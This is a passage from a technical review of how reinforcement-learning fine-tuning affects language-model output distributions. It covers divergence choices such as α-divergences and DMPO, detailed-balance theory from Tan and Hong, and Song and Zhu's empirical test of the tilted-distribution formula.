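The gains are large, but the method depends on recognizing when two responses give the same answer. In open-ended writing, the responses in a group usually all differ, so the correction would divide all rewards by the same number.

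### Changing the divergence

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the reverse KL divergence. Both directions of KL have the same optimum when the policy can represent the target, so this explanation holds only if the policy cannot represent it or training is incomplete. The paper's method, DMPO, adds a second loss to GRPO. Within each group of sampled responses, this loss pushes the policy's length-adjusted relative probabilities toward a softmax of the rewards. On NP-Bench, a set of hard optimization problems such as finding short routes, DMPO's solutions reached an average quality score of 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. This score does not measure how many different solutions the model finds. Because the groups are sampled from the current policy, the added loss cannot restore solutions that the policy has stopped producing.

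Germán Kruszewski and colleagues, including Dymetman, aimed at the filtered model directly in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2026). Reverse KL cannot serve for this purpose. It is infinite for any policy that gives wrong answers some probability, which includes all ordinary language models. They used α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL as α approaches zero to reverse KL as α approaches one. If p* is the filtered model, the divergence is

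(1 − Σ p*(y)^(1−α) π(y)^α) / (α(1 − α))

A small example shows what α controls. Suppose a problem has four correct answers, equally likely under the filtered model. A broad policy gives each one a probability of 1/8, so it is wrong half the time, while a narrow policy always gives the same correct answer.

| α | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 (forward KL) | 0.69 | Infinite |
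| 0.5 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 5.16 | 1.44 |
| Approaching 1 (reverse KL) | Infinite | 1.39 |

The broad policy is closer to the filtered model when α is below 2/3, and the narrow policy is closer when it is above. Dymetman reports the same pattern in experiments, where lower α gave more diverse solutions and varying α traded accuracy against coverage. But changing the divergence does not always reduce accuracy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that replacing reverse KL with forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative, improved the success rate both on a single attempt and over many.

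### Physical laws for trained models

Some papers assume that training has reached the tilted distribution, and derive laws of behavior from the formula. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, consider a model that repeatedly revises its own answer. If T(g | f) is the probability of turning answer f into answer g, they conclude that

log(T(g | f) / T(f | g)) = V(f) − V(g)

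for some function V of the answers, called a potential. This is detailed balance, a property of physical systems in equilibrium, where transitions between any two states are equally frequent in both directions. It rules out preferred cycles, such as a tendency to move from A to B to C and back to A.

Two further assumptions lead to this result. One is that the reward for a revision is h(g) − h(f), where h is the quality of an answer. The other is that the pretrained model satisfies

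π_pre(g | f) / π_pre(f | g) = p_data(g) / p_data(f)

where p_data is the frequency of each answer in the data. This second condition is already detailed balance, for the pretrained model. The theorem therefore shows that tilting preserves detailed balance, but gives no reason to expect it in the first place. Tan and Hong also prove that repeated revision moves the distribution of answers steadily closer to a stationary one, in KL divergence. That is true of any such process with a stationary distribution, so it is not evidence of detailed balance. They suggest that Gemini and Claude may settle faster than ChatGPT because of a property of their transition probabilities, but they do not measure it.

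Another of their results concerns training on right-or-wrong rewards. If p is the current accuracy and p′ the accuracy of the tilted distribution, then

KL(tilted distribution ‖ policy) = p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.5 and p′ = 0.9, the divergence is 0.37 nats. This holds if the policy can represent every distribution and training follows the natural gradient, which measures a step's size by how much it changes the probabilities. In that case, the relative proportions of the correct answers never change. Without these assumptions, the formula can fail badly. In Dymetman's three-token example, as β becomes very small, the policy and its target are both almost always correct, so the formula gives a divergence near zero, but the actual divergence from the filtered model is about 6.3 nats.

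In the feedback loop behind the expected-return argument, common answers tend to crowd out equally good but rarer ones. This tendency comes from the ordinary gradient on logits, not from the average reward alone. When the natural gradient maximizes only the average reward, the log-odds between two answers change at a rate equal to their difference in reward, so equally good answers keep their proportions.

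Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested the formula on real models. In one task, Qwen3.5-9B chose which of eight safety tests to run next. In the other, it moved between twelve checkpoints in a physics problem. With so few options, the researchers could estimate every transition probability from 4,096 samples per starting point. If Q is the probability before training and the reward u depends only on the destination, the formula gives

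T(j | i) = Q(j | i) exp(u(j) / β) / Z(i)

As β shrinks, a potential accounts for more and more of the difference between forward and backward transitions, even if Q does not satisfy detailed balance. This is because the reward's contribution to the log-odds grows as 1/β, while Q's stays the same.

Training did not reach the ideal optimum. To fit the measurements, Song and Zhu had to assume a β about three times the nominal one (3.04 times in one task and 3.45 in the other). With this adjustment, the predicted changes in transition probabilities correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 and 0.89. The transitions also agreed more closely with a potential as training progressed. Part of the correlation is unsurprising, since any successful training makes rewarded choices more likely. A choice among a dozen or fewer options is also a favorable case, because a network can represent almost any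 distribution over so few. The results therefore provide little evidence about distributions over whole responses.

| Result | Assumptions about the trained model | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance (Tan and Hong) | It is exactly the tilted distribution | Reward is a difference in quality; the pretrained model already satisfies detailed balance |
| Divergence from accuracy (Tan and Hong) | It can represent any distribution and follows the natural gradient | Rewards are zero or one |
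| Emerging potential (Song and Zhu) | It follows the tilted distribution after one adjustment of β per task | There are few possible states; reward depends only on the destination; β is small |
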